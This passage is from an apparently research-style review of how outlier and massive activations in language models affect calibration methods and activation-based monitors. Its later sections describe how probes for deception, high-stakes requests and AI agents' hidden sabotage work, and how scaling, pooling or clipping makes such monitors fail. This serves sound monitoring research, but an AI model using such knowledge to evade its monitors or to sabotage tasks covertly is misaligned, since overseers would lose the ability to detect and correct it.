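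*Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration* (Tao, Dong and Xu, 2024) measured ECE directly. It also compared images that a ResNet-50 misclassified with over 95% confidence to images it classified correctly at the same confidence. Some features were much larger for the misclassified images, so clipping removed more from them. Clipping raised the average entropy of their predictions from 0.08 to 0.57, and that of the correct predictions from 0.003 to 0.15.

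The method clips each feature to the range $[-c, c]$, with $c$ chosen on a validation set in the same way as $T$. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, it cut the ResNet-50's ECE from 4.34% to 1.10%, while temperature scaling reached 1.39%. The lowest ECE for a normally trained network was 0.96%, in a ResNet-110. Clipping beat temperature scaling in nine of ten combinations of network and dataset. The exception was a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, where ECE was 3.08% with clipping and 1.65% with temperature scaling.

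The clipping threshold needs care because a poor choice can worsen calibration without much effect on accuracy. The best threshold for the ResNet-50 was 0.23. At 0.15, its accuracy was still similar, but its ECE exceeded 25% because the model had become badly underconfident.

Clipping may not be the best way to adjust such features. In *Scaling for Training-Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed a related method that zeroes an image's small features and enlarges the rest. They found that enlarging features helped to detect unfamiliar images, while zeroing them made detection worse. Multiplying all of an image's features by one factor also preserves the classifier's ranking of the classes, apart from any effect of its bias terms.

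Multiplying a language model's whole hidden state by one factor before the final normalisation would do almost nothing, because RMSNorm would cancel the factor. Multiplying it after the normalisation would amount to temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input.

### Why the result may not carry over

Clipping an image classifier's final features changes the inputs to a single linear calculation. In a language model, every later layer takes its input from the residual stream through normalisation, so clipping in an early or middle layer changes many later calculations.

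Clipping further from the output failed even in image classifiers. Tao and colleagues clipped different parts of the same ResNet-50:

| Values clipped | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.34% | 95.05% |
| Logits | 1.21% | 94.62% |
| Last layer of features | 1.10% | 94.93% |
| One layer earlier | 4.42% | 94.95% |
| Two layers earlier | 14.42% | 78.12% |

ReAct showed the same pattern. Clipping after any of the first three of ResNet-50's four main stages made detection worse than no clipping.

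The large values also have different causes. Sun, Guo and Li attribute those in their image networks partly to batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages stored during training that do not suit unfamiliar images. Language models that use RMSNorm or LayerNorm do not have this problem, because these methods calculate the scale from the input. Clipping could still help them, since ReAct also helped a network with group normalisation, which calculates its scale from the input too. The improvement was smaller, with the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted falling from 66.3% to 51.6%.

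A bigger obstacle is that massive activations hardly vary between texts, so their size cannot show which texts a model is overconfident on. Clipping helped the image classifiers because large features were more common when the model was wrong or the image was unfamiliar.

Transformers may also have less to gain from clipping. Feature clipping lowered a vision transformer's ECE only from 5.24% to 5.04%. On 50,000 ImageNet test images, that model never gave a wrong answer with more than 95% confidence, while a ResNet-50 did so 161 times.

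### Clipping in the middle layers

In the middle layers, a low threshold cuts massive activations at the sink token, which can change the sink's key and damage later predictions. Severe damage probably lowers the model's confidence, as happened when Yu and colleagues removed a super weight. ECE can then improve simply because confidence is low on every prediction.

Milder clipping could lower or raise the model's confidence. Stolfo and colleagues found that some entropy neurons depend on attention heads that detect repetition. If clipping weakens the attention sink and these heads attend more to the text, the neurons could become more active and make the model less confident. If clipping disrupts the heads instead, confidence could rise.

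Clipping persistent outlier dimensions makes the other dimensions larger in the copy of the activations that each block reads. That increase does not determine the size of the block's output or its effect on later blocks, so we cannot use it to predict in general how clipping will change the model's final confidence.

### Clipping in the last layer

Clipping a large dimension with a small gain before the final normalisation should raise confidence. The earlier hidden state had 2,047 ordinary values of 1 and an outlier of 50. Clipping the outlier at 20 reduces the root mean square from 1.49 to 1.09. If the gain removes the outlier's direct effect on the logits, all the logits become 36% larger. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 become about 5.5, 2.7 and 0, and the top probability rises from 0.87 to 0.93.

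The size of the increase varies by token. At a token whose ordinary values are all 2, the same clip makes the logits only 12% larger, so the temperature of 1.36 that would undo the increase at the earlier token would overcorrect here. Because no single temperature corrects both tokens, clipping could improve calibration beyond what temperature scaling can achieve, but it could also remove a difference in scale that the model uses to express uncertainty.

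*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that attention heads and feed-forward blocks in the final layer also keep models from giving overconfident answers. If clipping disturbs this process, it could raise confidence too.

Clipping after the final normalisation is the closest equivalent to feature clipping in image classifiers, because only the unembedding matrix follows. For a set of outlier dimensions $O$, the logit of token $t$ changes by

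$$\Delta\text{logit}_t=\sum_{i\in O}\big(\text{clip}(c_i)-c_i\big)\,u_{ti}$$

where $c_i$ is the activation and $u_{ti}$ the matching entry in the unembedding matrix. If $c_i$ is similar on every text, so is the change, and clipping works like a fixed adjustment to each word's score.

In most of the models that Macocco and colleagues studied, that adjustment would weaken the preference for common words. In the invented example above, the outlier dimensions added 5 to the score for "the" and 1 to the score for any other word. If a clip halves both amounts, the probability of "States" rises from 98% to 99.8% where it is the correct word. Where "the" is correct and its rival is "its", the probability of "the" falls from 95% to 73%. The model's top choice stays the same in both cases.

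### The nearest test on a language model

The closest experiment is in *INSIDE* (2024), which clips features in the second-to-last layer of LLaMA-7B while calculating a score for detecting hallucinations. It took the idea from ReAct and similar methods. The study tests how to detect false answers, so it doesn't show whether clipping brings the model's probabilities closer to its accuracy.

INSIDE stores recent activations and uses their percentiles to set separate upper and lower clipping limits for each dimension. A dimension that is always near 50 has limits near 50, so clipping changes only values that are unusual for that dimension. This is closer to the principle behind ReAct than a global threshold, which would mostly clip dimensions whose values are always large.

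### CORAL corrects probabilities from a learned signal

Two methods from 2026 use patterns spread across the hidden state instead of its largest coordinates. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, train a probe to predict how wrong a model's probabilities are on multiple-choice questions. For option $j$ with probability $p_j$, the probe's target is

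$$r_j=y_j-p_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The model reads the question once with each option attached. CORAL averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens, and a small neural network predicts $r_j$ from that average. After subtracting the mean prediction across the options to get $\tilde r_j$, it calculates

$$p'_j=\frac{\max(p_j+\gamma\tilde r_j,0)}{\sum_k\max(p_k+\gamma\tilde r_k,0)}$$

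with $\gamma=1$ usually working best. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the predicted corrections are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the new probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The top answer has changed, which temperature scaling could never do. Although Miao and colleagues call this steering, CORAL does not edit the residual stream. It reads hidden states and then changes the answer probabilities.

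The table shows results for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained one probe on MMLU questions and another on RACE and CommonsenseQA, then tested the second on the last four benchmarks without retraining.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Accuracy with CORAL | ECE | ECE with CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3% | 64.2% | 18.5% | 3.3% |
| RACE | 61.4% | 74.9% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7% | 74.4% | 15.0% | 8.8% |
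| ARC-Challenge | 61.9% | 73.5% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| HellaSwag | 81.2% | 82.4% | 32.9% | 3.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 50.4% | 63.2% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Math-MC | 44.9% | 45.7% | 20.2% | 3.2% |

Across three models with 7 billion parameters, ECE on the four unseen benchmarks fell by 49% on average. The main comparisons do not include temperature scaling, which could have used the same labelled questions, so the drop in ECE alone does not show that the probe was necessary. However, the probe also improved accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot do because it does not change which answer the model ranks highest.

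Miao and colleagues also looked for single features that control calibration. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many features, with only a few active at once. Removing one of 300 selected features changed ECE by 0.0125 percentage points on average. These features are learned directions, not outlier dimensions, so the result does not rule out an effect from clipping.

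### Steering the confidence a model states

CORAL corrects confidence measured from the softmax's token probabilities. A model can also state its confidence in its output, for example by writing "80". These two measures can differ greatly, and a method that improves one may leave the other unchanged.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, worked on stated confidence. They found that one direction in the hidden state predicts whether the model will answer correctly, and that another, almost perpendicular to it, predicts the confidence it states. Their method connects the two in two stages:

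1. A probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question and estimates the chance of a correct answer.
2. In a separate run that asks only for a confidence rating, steering along the second direction moves the stated confidence towards that estimate.

Miao and Ungar set the steering strength separately for each question. They first measured how each strength affected the average stated confidence on validation questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a strength of −0.5 lowered it from 45% to 29% on a set of maths problems. They then used these measurements to find the strength that should make the stated confidence match the probe's estimate.

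| Model | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, stated after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 14.9% | 3.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.5% | 35.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0% | 36.0% | 10.7% |

Steering cut the error by factors of about 4, 11 and 3, although the paper reports a four- to sevenfold improvement. These figures compare each question's average stated confidence with the share of 50 attempts that were correct, so they are not directly comparable with CORAL's. The table also omits the probe's own estimate, which would be a useful baseline. If that estimate is already well calibrated, an application could show it to the user without steering the model.

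Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared steering with simpler corrections in *Wired for Overconfidence*. They steered ten feed-forward blocks and attention heads that raise stated confidence, and also tried replacing those components' outputs with averages.

| Model and questions | ECE, unchanged | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Mean replacement | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 56.8% | 30.2% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
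| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 17.6% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 16.6% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 50.7% | 24.5% | 3.6% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 55.5% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 37.4% | 10.3% |

Platt scaling uses labelled examples to fit a curve from the model's stated scores to observed accuracy. It beat the best steering in all four cases without changing the model. Temperature scaling did poorly on the three sets with the largest errors, probably because it cannot move a score from above 50% to below 50%. Zhao and colleagues present steering mainly as evidence about what causes overconfidence, not as a better calibration method.

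Their results also show why ECE should be paired with a second measure. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced ECE from 6.3% to 2.0% but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161.

Simpler changes at inference time have had less success with confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes tests of five prompting and decoding methods, none of which clips outliers, on 4,422 questions. When the methods had to preserve at least 97% of correct answers, none removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors.

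### A test of clipping against temperature scaling

A direct experiment should use models that depend on outliers to different degrees. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B lose accuracy when their last-layer outlier dimensions are zeroed, while Gemma 2 9B hardly changes and also survives the zeroing of its massive activations. Qwen3-Next would add a model with a persistent outlier dimension but no prominent massive activations. Base and instruction-tuned versions should both be included, with a start token before every text. Clipping should be tested separately at four places:

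| Place | Main target |
|---|---|
| Middle layers, sink tokens only | Massive activations |
| Middle layers, all other tokens | Persistent outlier dimensions |
| Last layer, before normalisation | The divisor that scales all the logits |
| Last layer, after normalisation | Last-layer outlier dimensions |

Clipping thresholds must suit each model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30–40 in Llama 3 8B. The Llama figure may be low because the measurements left out the start token. Researchers could reduce each outlier dimension to 90%, 75%, 50% and 25% of its usual size and compare the results with those from percentile limits like the ones in INSIDE. For massive activations, they should also test shrinking all the values at a token by the same factor, which preserves their ratios.

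The experiment needs these controls:

- temperature scaling of the unmodified model
- temperature scaling of the clipped model, with $T$ chosen again
- a change of the same total size spread over random dimensions, because clipping small random values would change almost nothing
- replacement of each outlier value with its average over many texts, calculated separately for sink tokens and ordinary tokens.

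Replacing an activation with its mean is not always neutral. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that averaging hidden states from high- and low-confidence answers does not produce medium confidence. This matters little for a nearly constant massive activation, but more for an outlier dimension whose values depend on the text.

Researchers should choose the thresholds and temperatures on one set of questions and measure the results once on another. A third set should cover subjects that the first doesn't, because ReAct helped on unfamiliar inputs. Each set should contain easy and hard questions, with results reported separately for the two groups.

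The test set must be large, because chance alone produces some calibration error. With 1,000 questions in ten equal bins and accuracy near 80% in each, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 3%. With 10,000 questions, the expected ECE would be about 1%. CORAL's 3.3% on 2,800 MMLU questions, measured with 25 bins, may therefore be close to what a perfectly calibrated model would score on that test.

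An evaluation of clipping should use the Brier score and the average negative log probability of the correct answer as its main measures. It should also report expected calibration error (ECE), signed overconfidence, accuracy and changed answers, with separate results for confidence based on token probabilities and stated confidence.

One version of the experiment should take the answer from the unmodified model and use a second, clipped run only to calculate confidence. Clipping could then improve the confidence estimate without changing any answers. Sun, Guo and Li suggest something similar for ReAct, where the original activations can be used again once an image has been classified as familiar.

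Clipping would be worth using if the clipped model, with its own temperature, had better Brier scores and log probabilities than the unmodified model with temperature scaling, on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. If the two scored equally well, temperature scaling alone would be the safer choice, since it adds only the single number $T$.

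## Do outlier dimensions distort monitoring, and does clipping help?

A few outlier dimensions can dominate measurements of a model's hidden states, and correcting for them can make a failing monitor work. A monitor reads a copy of the hidden state, so its designers can rescale, clip or drop dimensions in that copy without changing the model. No published study appears to have tested whether clipping inside the forward pass makes a monitor more accurate.

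### Two unrelated vectors that look alike

Researchers often compare hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It is a sum with one term for each dimension:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i}\frac{u_iv_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A dimension that is large in both vectors can account for nearly all of the sum. In the invented example below, the first dimension averages 48 over many tokens, the other two average 0, and all three have a standard deviation of 4.

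| Version | $u$ | $v$ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (50, 3, 4) | (50, 4, −3) | 0.99 |
| First dimension removed | (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 0 |
| Each dimension standardised | (0.5, 0.75, 1) | (0.5, 1, −0.75) | 0.14 |

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this effect in four older models with 768 dimensions. They measured the similarity between random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, then removed the dimensions that contributed most to it. The last two columns give the share of the variation in the original similarities that the remaining dimensions still explained.

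| Model and layer | Average similarity | Share from the top dimension | Explained without the top one | Explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

The low figures in the last column show that these dimensions vary across tokens as well as being large, so they largely determine which tokens appear similar. If they had the same large value at every token, they would raise all the similarities but mostly preserve their ranking.

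The study predates the distinction between massive activations and persistent outlier dimensions, and its "rogue dimensions" have features of both. Their averages are far from zero, and they respond strongly to full stops and the first token. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for pairs of tokens elsewhere.

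Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean $\mu_i$ over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They checked the result against human ratings of how similar pairs of words are. Standardising improved agreement in every layer except BERT's early ones, and it worked best of the methods they tried. Subtracting the mean alone did little in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary widely. The later layers had seemed to lose information about word meaning, but after standardising they matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers or better.

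Massive activations can undermine this remedy if they are included when calculating the mean and standard deviation. Suppose one token in 1,000 has a value of 2,557 in some dimension and the others have values near zero. The standard deviation of that dimension is about 81, so standardising shrinks an ordinary difference of 0.2 to 0.0025 and leaves the massive activation nearly 32 standard deviations from the mean. Excluding such tokens from the calculation, or standardising them separately, avoids the problem.

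### How a linear probe handles large dimensions

Most monitors that read activations use a probe instead of a similarity score. A linear probe multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, adds a constant $b$, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A trained probe learns its weights from labelled examples. If a large dimension has nearly the same value on every input, it adds a nearly constant amount to the probe's output, which the bias $b$ can cancel, so a dimension's size alone does not make the probe fail.

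To avoid fitting noise, researchers often add a regularisation penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A dimension that varies by 100 needs a weight of 0.01 to move the score by 1, while a dimension that varies by 1 needs a weight of 1. The penalty on the second weight is 10,000 times as large, so training favours the first dimension even if both are equally informative.

Standardising gives every dimension the same spread and removes that advantage. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier work trained linear probes on raw activations. It also points out that standardising cannot change which examples a linear probe could separate in principle, because the step only rescales and shifts each dimension:

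$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{h_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}+b=\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i}\,h_i+\Big(b-\sum_i\frac{w_i\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)$$

Standardising therefore affects only which weights the training finds. Afterwards, researchers can fold it into the probe and apply the probe to raw activations without extra computation. They must do this conversion if they also use the probe's direction to edit the model. *Refit the Probe* (2026) divides the learned weights by the standard deviations before removing the direction, because the unconverted weights give a different direction from the one the probe measures.

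### A monitor that failed without standardising

The clearest comparison comes from *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026), which tries to recover an answer that a model has learned but does not give. The method presents the model with a question and several candidate answers, and records the hidden state at the end of each answer. On questions the model can answer, it computes the average difference between the hidden states of the correct and wrong answers. For a new question, it picks the answer whose hidden state has the largest dot product with that difference.

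On Gemma 3, this method had a balanced accuracy of 38.9% with raw activations and 73.5% with standardised ones. Guessing would give 25%, and accuracy was between 28% and 40% on questions that the tested models could not answer. The method was therefore almost useless with Gemma 3's raw activations, even though they contained the information.

This kind of probe is especially vulnerable because it does not reduce the weight of noisy dimensions. Suppose an outlier dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and carries no information about the answer. With 200 four-option questions, chance alone would give it a weight of about 8. Because its values vary by about 100, that weight adds noise of about 800 to each option's score. A useful dimension, with a standard deviation of 1 and a true difference of 1 between correct and incorrect options, adds only 1 to the correct option's lead. Standardising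 the dimensions reduces the outlier's noise to about 0.08.

Dingeto's result shows that uneven scaling can ruin a monitor, but we cannot tell which kind of outlier was responsible because the method rescales every dimension.

### What other published probes do

Other recent monitors use trained probes and handle large values differently. None of the four studies below compares the same probe with and without outlier dimensions. All four report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

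McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. The probes took as input the unnormalised residual stream at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The best ones averaged over all tokens, with or without learned weights, and reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on datasets they were not trained on. Large raw values evidently do not prevent a probe from working. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

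Including the first token in an average can create a misleading signal. A massive activation of 2,557 adds 25.6 to its dimension's average over 100 tokens, 2.6 over 1,000 tokens and 0.26 over 10,000, so the average varies with the length of the text. If the harmful examples in the training data are longer, a probe can learn to detect length instead of harm. There is a related risk with probes that learn how much attention to give each token, because a weight of 0.01 on that dimension would add about 26 to the first token's score.

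Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, scaled each token's vector to length 1 before averaging, which keeps a massive activation from dominating the average. On a version of GPT-4o, this did much worse than reading only the last token. The two methods differed in both scaling and choice of tokens, so the comparison does not show which difference made the results worse. For raw activations read at a single token, strong regularisation worked best.

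They also tested max-pooling, which keeps each dimension's highest value across the text. It made probes on raw activations worse. Massive activations may be part of the reason. When a dimension has a large positive massive activation, its maximum is nearly always the first token's fixed value, so max-pooling discards the dimension's values at later tokens.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a different problem with averages in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained two probes on short texts and tested them on cyberattack requests hidden in very long prompts. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the requests, while a probe that took the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, with learned weights, missed 3%. The researchers attribute the linear probe's failure to dilution, because the harmful part is a tiny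 share of a long prompt. If Gemini has massive activations, their share of the average would also shrink toward zero in long prompts, which would take the linear probe outside the range it saw in training. The paper does not examine this.

In the same paper, a linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had a median AUROC of 0.814 over a set of public datasets, while an earlier study's logistic regression, also a linear classifier, reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Outliers could make such settings more harmful because Adam moves all weights at a similar speed. In the listed 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, each weight could change by only about 0.1, which is plenty for a dimension that varies by 100 but may be too little for one that varies by 0.2.

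In *Telling FIBS*, the most recent of these studies, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations labelled for whether they contained a knowing falsehood. They then used the probes to catch AI agents carrying out hidden side tasks. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one sabotage test and 98.0% on another, slightly above the best text monitors that saw only the agents' actions (97.7% and 97.6%).

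Their probes differ in how they scale activations:

- The linear probe divides each layer's hidden state by one fixed number, so an outlier stays as dominant as it was.
- The "axial" probe, a small transformer, subtracts each dimension's mean before dividing by a fixed number.
- The covariance probe normalises each token separately, so an outlier shrinks the token's other dimensions.

On the model Kimi K3, the second and third probes both reached 0.98 in the first sabotage test, while the linear probe reached 0.89. Scaling may explain the difference, but the second and third probes also read many tokens at once and have far more parameters. The researchers chose settings with no weight decay for all their probes, which removes the penalty that favours large dimensions. They also balanced the training data for length and read only the final exchange, which usually excludes the first token.

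### Sparse autoencoders reconstruct the outlier first

Some monitors read the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw dimensions. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few of these features with as little squared error as possible. Squaring gives large values much more weight. A 1% error in a massive activation of 2,557 adds about 650 to the squared error, while leaving out an ordinary value of 0.2 adds 0.04.

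Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the consequences in ten models. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. This is the same concentration that produces the compression valleys described earlier. If $w_1$ is that direction's share of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

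$$\text{total error}\approx(1-w_1)\times\text{error in everything else}$$

When the main direction holds 99.9% of the variance ($w_1=0.999$), failing to explain 33% of the rest adds only 0.033% to the overall error. Their autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction, which a monitor would need to tell texts apart.

The features were also unreliable. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one, then trained a second autoencoder from a different random start. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in the second autoencoder, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. The usual training objective limits how many features are active but not how strongly, so many different groups of features can add up to the same dominant direction. Within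 each group, the features' other parts cancel out, and removing one feature disrupts that cancellation. An alarm built on such a feature might not be reproducible after the autoencoder is retrained.

To solve this, they remove the dominant direction before passing the hidden state to the autoencoder, then add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Replacing the original hidden state with this reconstruction harmed the model's predictions up to 44% less than using a standard autoencoder's reconstruction. Adding the direction back matters in that test because later layers still depend on the massive activations.

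Leaving out the first token is simpler but less reliable. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. This helps explain an earlier result in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which excluded the start token. The paper found that one or two directions were enough to explain 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models like Qwen2.5-1.5B, while models like Llama 3 8B needed hundreds.

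Long vectors can cause problems even when no single direction dominates. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) found 55,789 features in a standard autoencoder that responded mainly to a vector's length. Of their nonzero activations, 86% fell on the longest quarter of token vectors, compared with the 25% expected if activation were unrelated to length. The autoencoder limits how many features can be active, so these left few slots for features that describe content. The paper instead scores features by cosine similarity.

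Other researchers rescale the autoencoder's inputs. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) standardises them before training, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) folds the mean and standard deviation back into the autoencoder's weights afterwards. In image models, *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) trains a separate autoencoder on the 2.37% of image patches with the longest vectors. Researchers could do the same for sink tokens in language models.

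### Clipping the copy or clipping the model

All these corrections act on a monitor's copy of the activations, so they don't change the model's output. They differ in what they discard.

| Change to the copy | Effect on an outlier dimension | What a linear probe can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Divide everything by one fixed number | Stays as dominant as before | Nothing |
| Standardise each dimension | Gets the same spread as the rest | Nothing |
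| Scale each token's vector to length 1 | Shrinks the token's other dimensions | The vector's overall size |
| Clip at a threshold | Larger values all become equal | Differences above the threshold |
| Drop the dimension | Disappears | Everything the dimension held |

Standardising each dimension is usually the best first choice for a linear probe. Its main drawback is that it also enlarges dimensions that hardly vary, which may contain mostly noise, so the probe still needs some regularisation. Whichever transformation researchers choose, they must apply it both when they train the probe and when they use it.

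Clipping inside the forward pass is very different, because every later layer then works with the altered values. A probe trained beforehand can fail even at the layer where the clipping happens. Its score changes by

$$\Delta s=\sum_i w_i\,\big(\text{clip}(h_i)-h_i\big)$$

If a persistent outlier dimension has a value of 50 and a weight of 0.02, clipping it at 20 lowers the probe's score by 0.6. A text that the probe rated at 50% would drop to about 35%, and the monitor might no longer flag it. If the shift is the same for every text, changing $b$ corrects it. But if the clipping has changed attention and the content of ordinary tokens, a probe in a later layer would need retraining, because no change to $b$ would correct it.

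Clipping also changes the model being monitored. If a clipped agent makes clumsier attempts at sabotage, its monitor may seem to improve because the sabotage is easier to detect. A fair test would run the original and clipped models on the same stored transcripts, retrain a probe for each, and compare how many harmful cases the probes catch at the same false-positive rate. It should also include a probe trained on a standardised copy of the original activations, since clipping the model is worth the risk only if it gives better detection than this probe.

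Running a clipped copy of the model alongside the original, only for monitoring, would leave the original's behaviour unchanged. But it would require a second forward pass, and probes need little computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes use about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors with similar accuracy.

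### When a large dimension carries signal

A dimension's effect on similarity scores is a poor guide to its importance. Timkey and van Schijndel found that zeroing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predictions. Macocco and colleagues found that zeroing last-layer outlier dimensions changed the predictions substantially in most of the larger models they tested, where those dimensions push predictions towards common words. Dropping large values could also discard useful information from domain-critical dimensions, which respond to a text's subject.

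Clipping an outlier dimension can erase a signal it carries, even if the clipped value is still large. If the dimension is typically 140 on honest answers and 150 on deceptive ones, clipping at 100 turns both values into 100. Standardising the original values instead, with a mean of 145 and a standard deviation of 5, turns them into −1 and 1, which a probe can separate easily.

The size of an outlier is unlikely to be a good general warning sign. Massive activations hardly change between texts, and rogue dimensions mostly track position and punctuation, so an alarm for large values would go off at first tokens and full stops. The covariance probe also detected more sabotage than the other probes on two of the three largest models, even though its normalisation discards each token's overall size. The probe could still use an outlier's size relative to the same token's other activations.

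An unusual change in activation size could be more informative in some situations. Long runs of a repeated word produce sink-like hidden states at normally ordinary tokens, so a sudden rise there could reveal an attempt to trigger the failure that Yona and colleagues studied. If the first token lacks its usual massive activation, someone may have altered the model's weights or clipped its activations. Both ideas need testing against simple checks for repeated text or modified files, which might catch the same problems with less computation.
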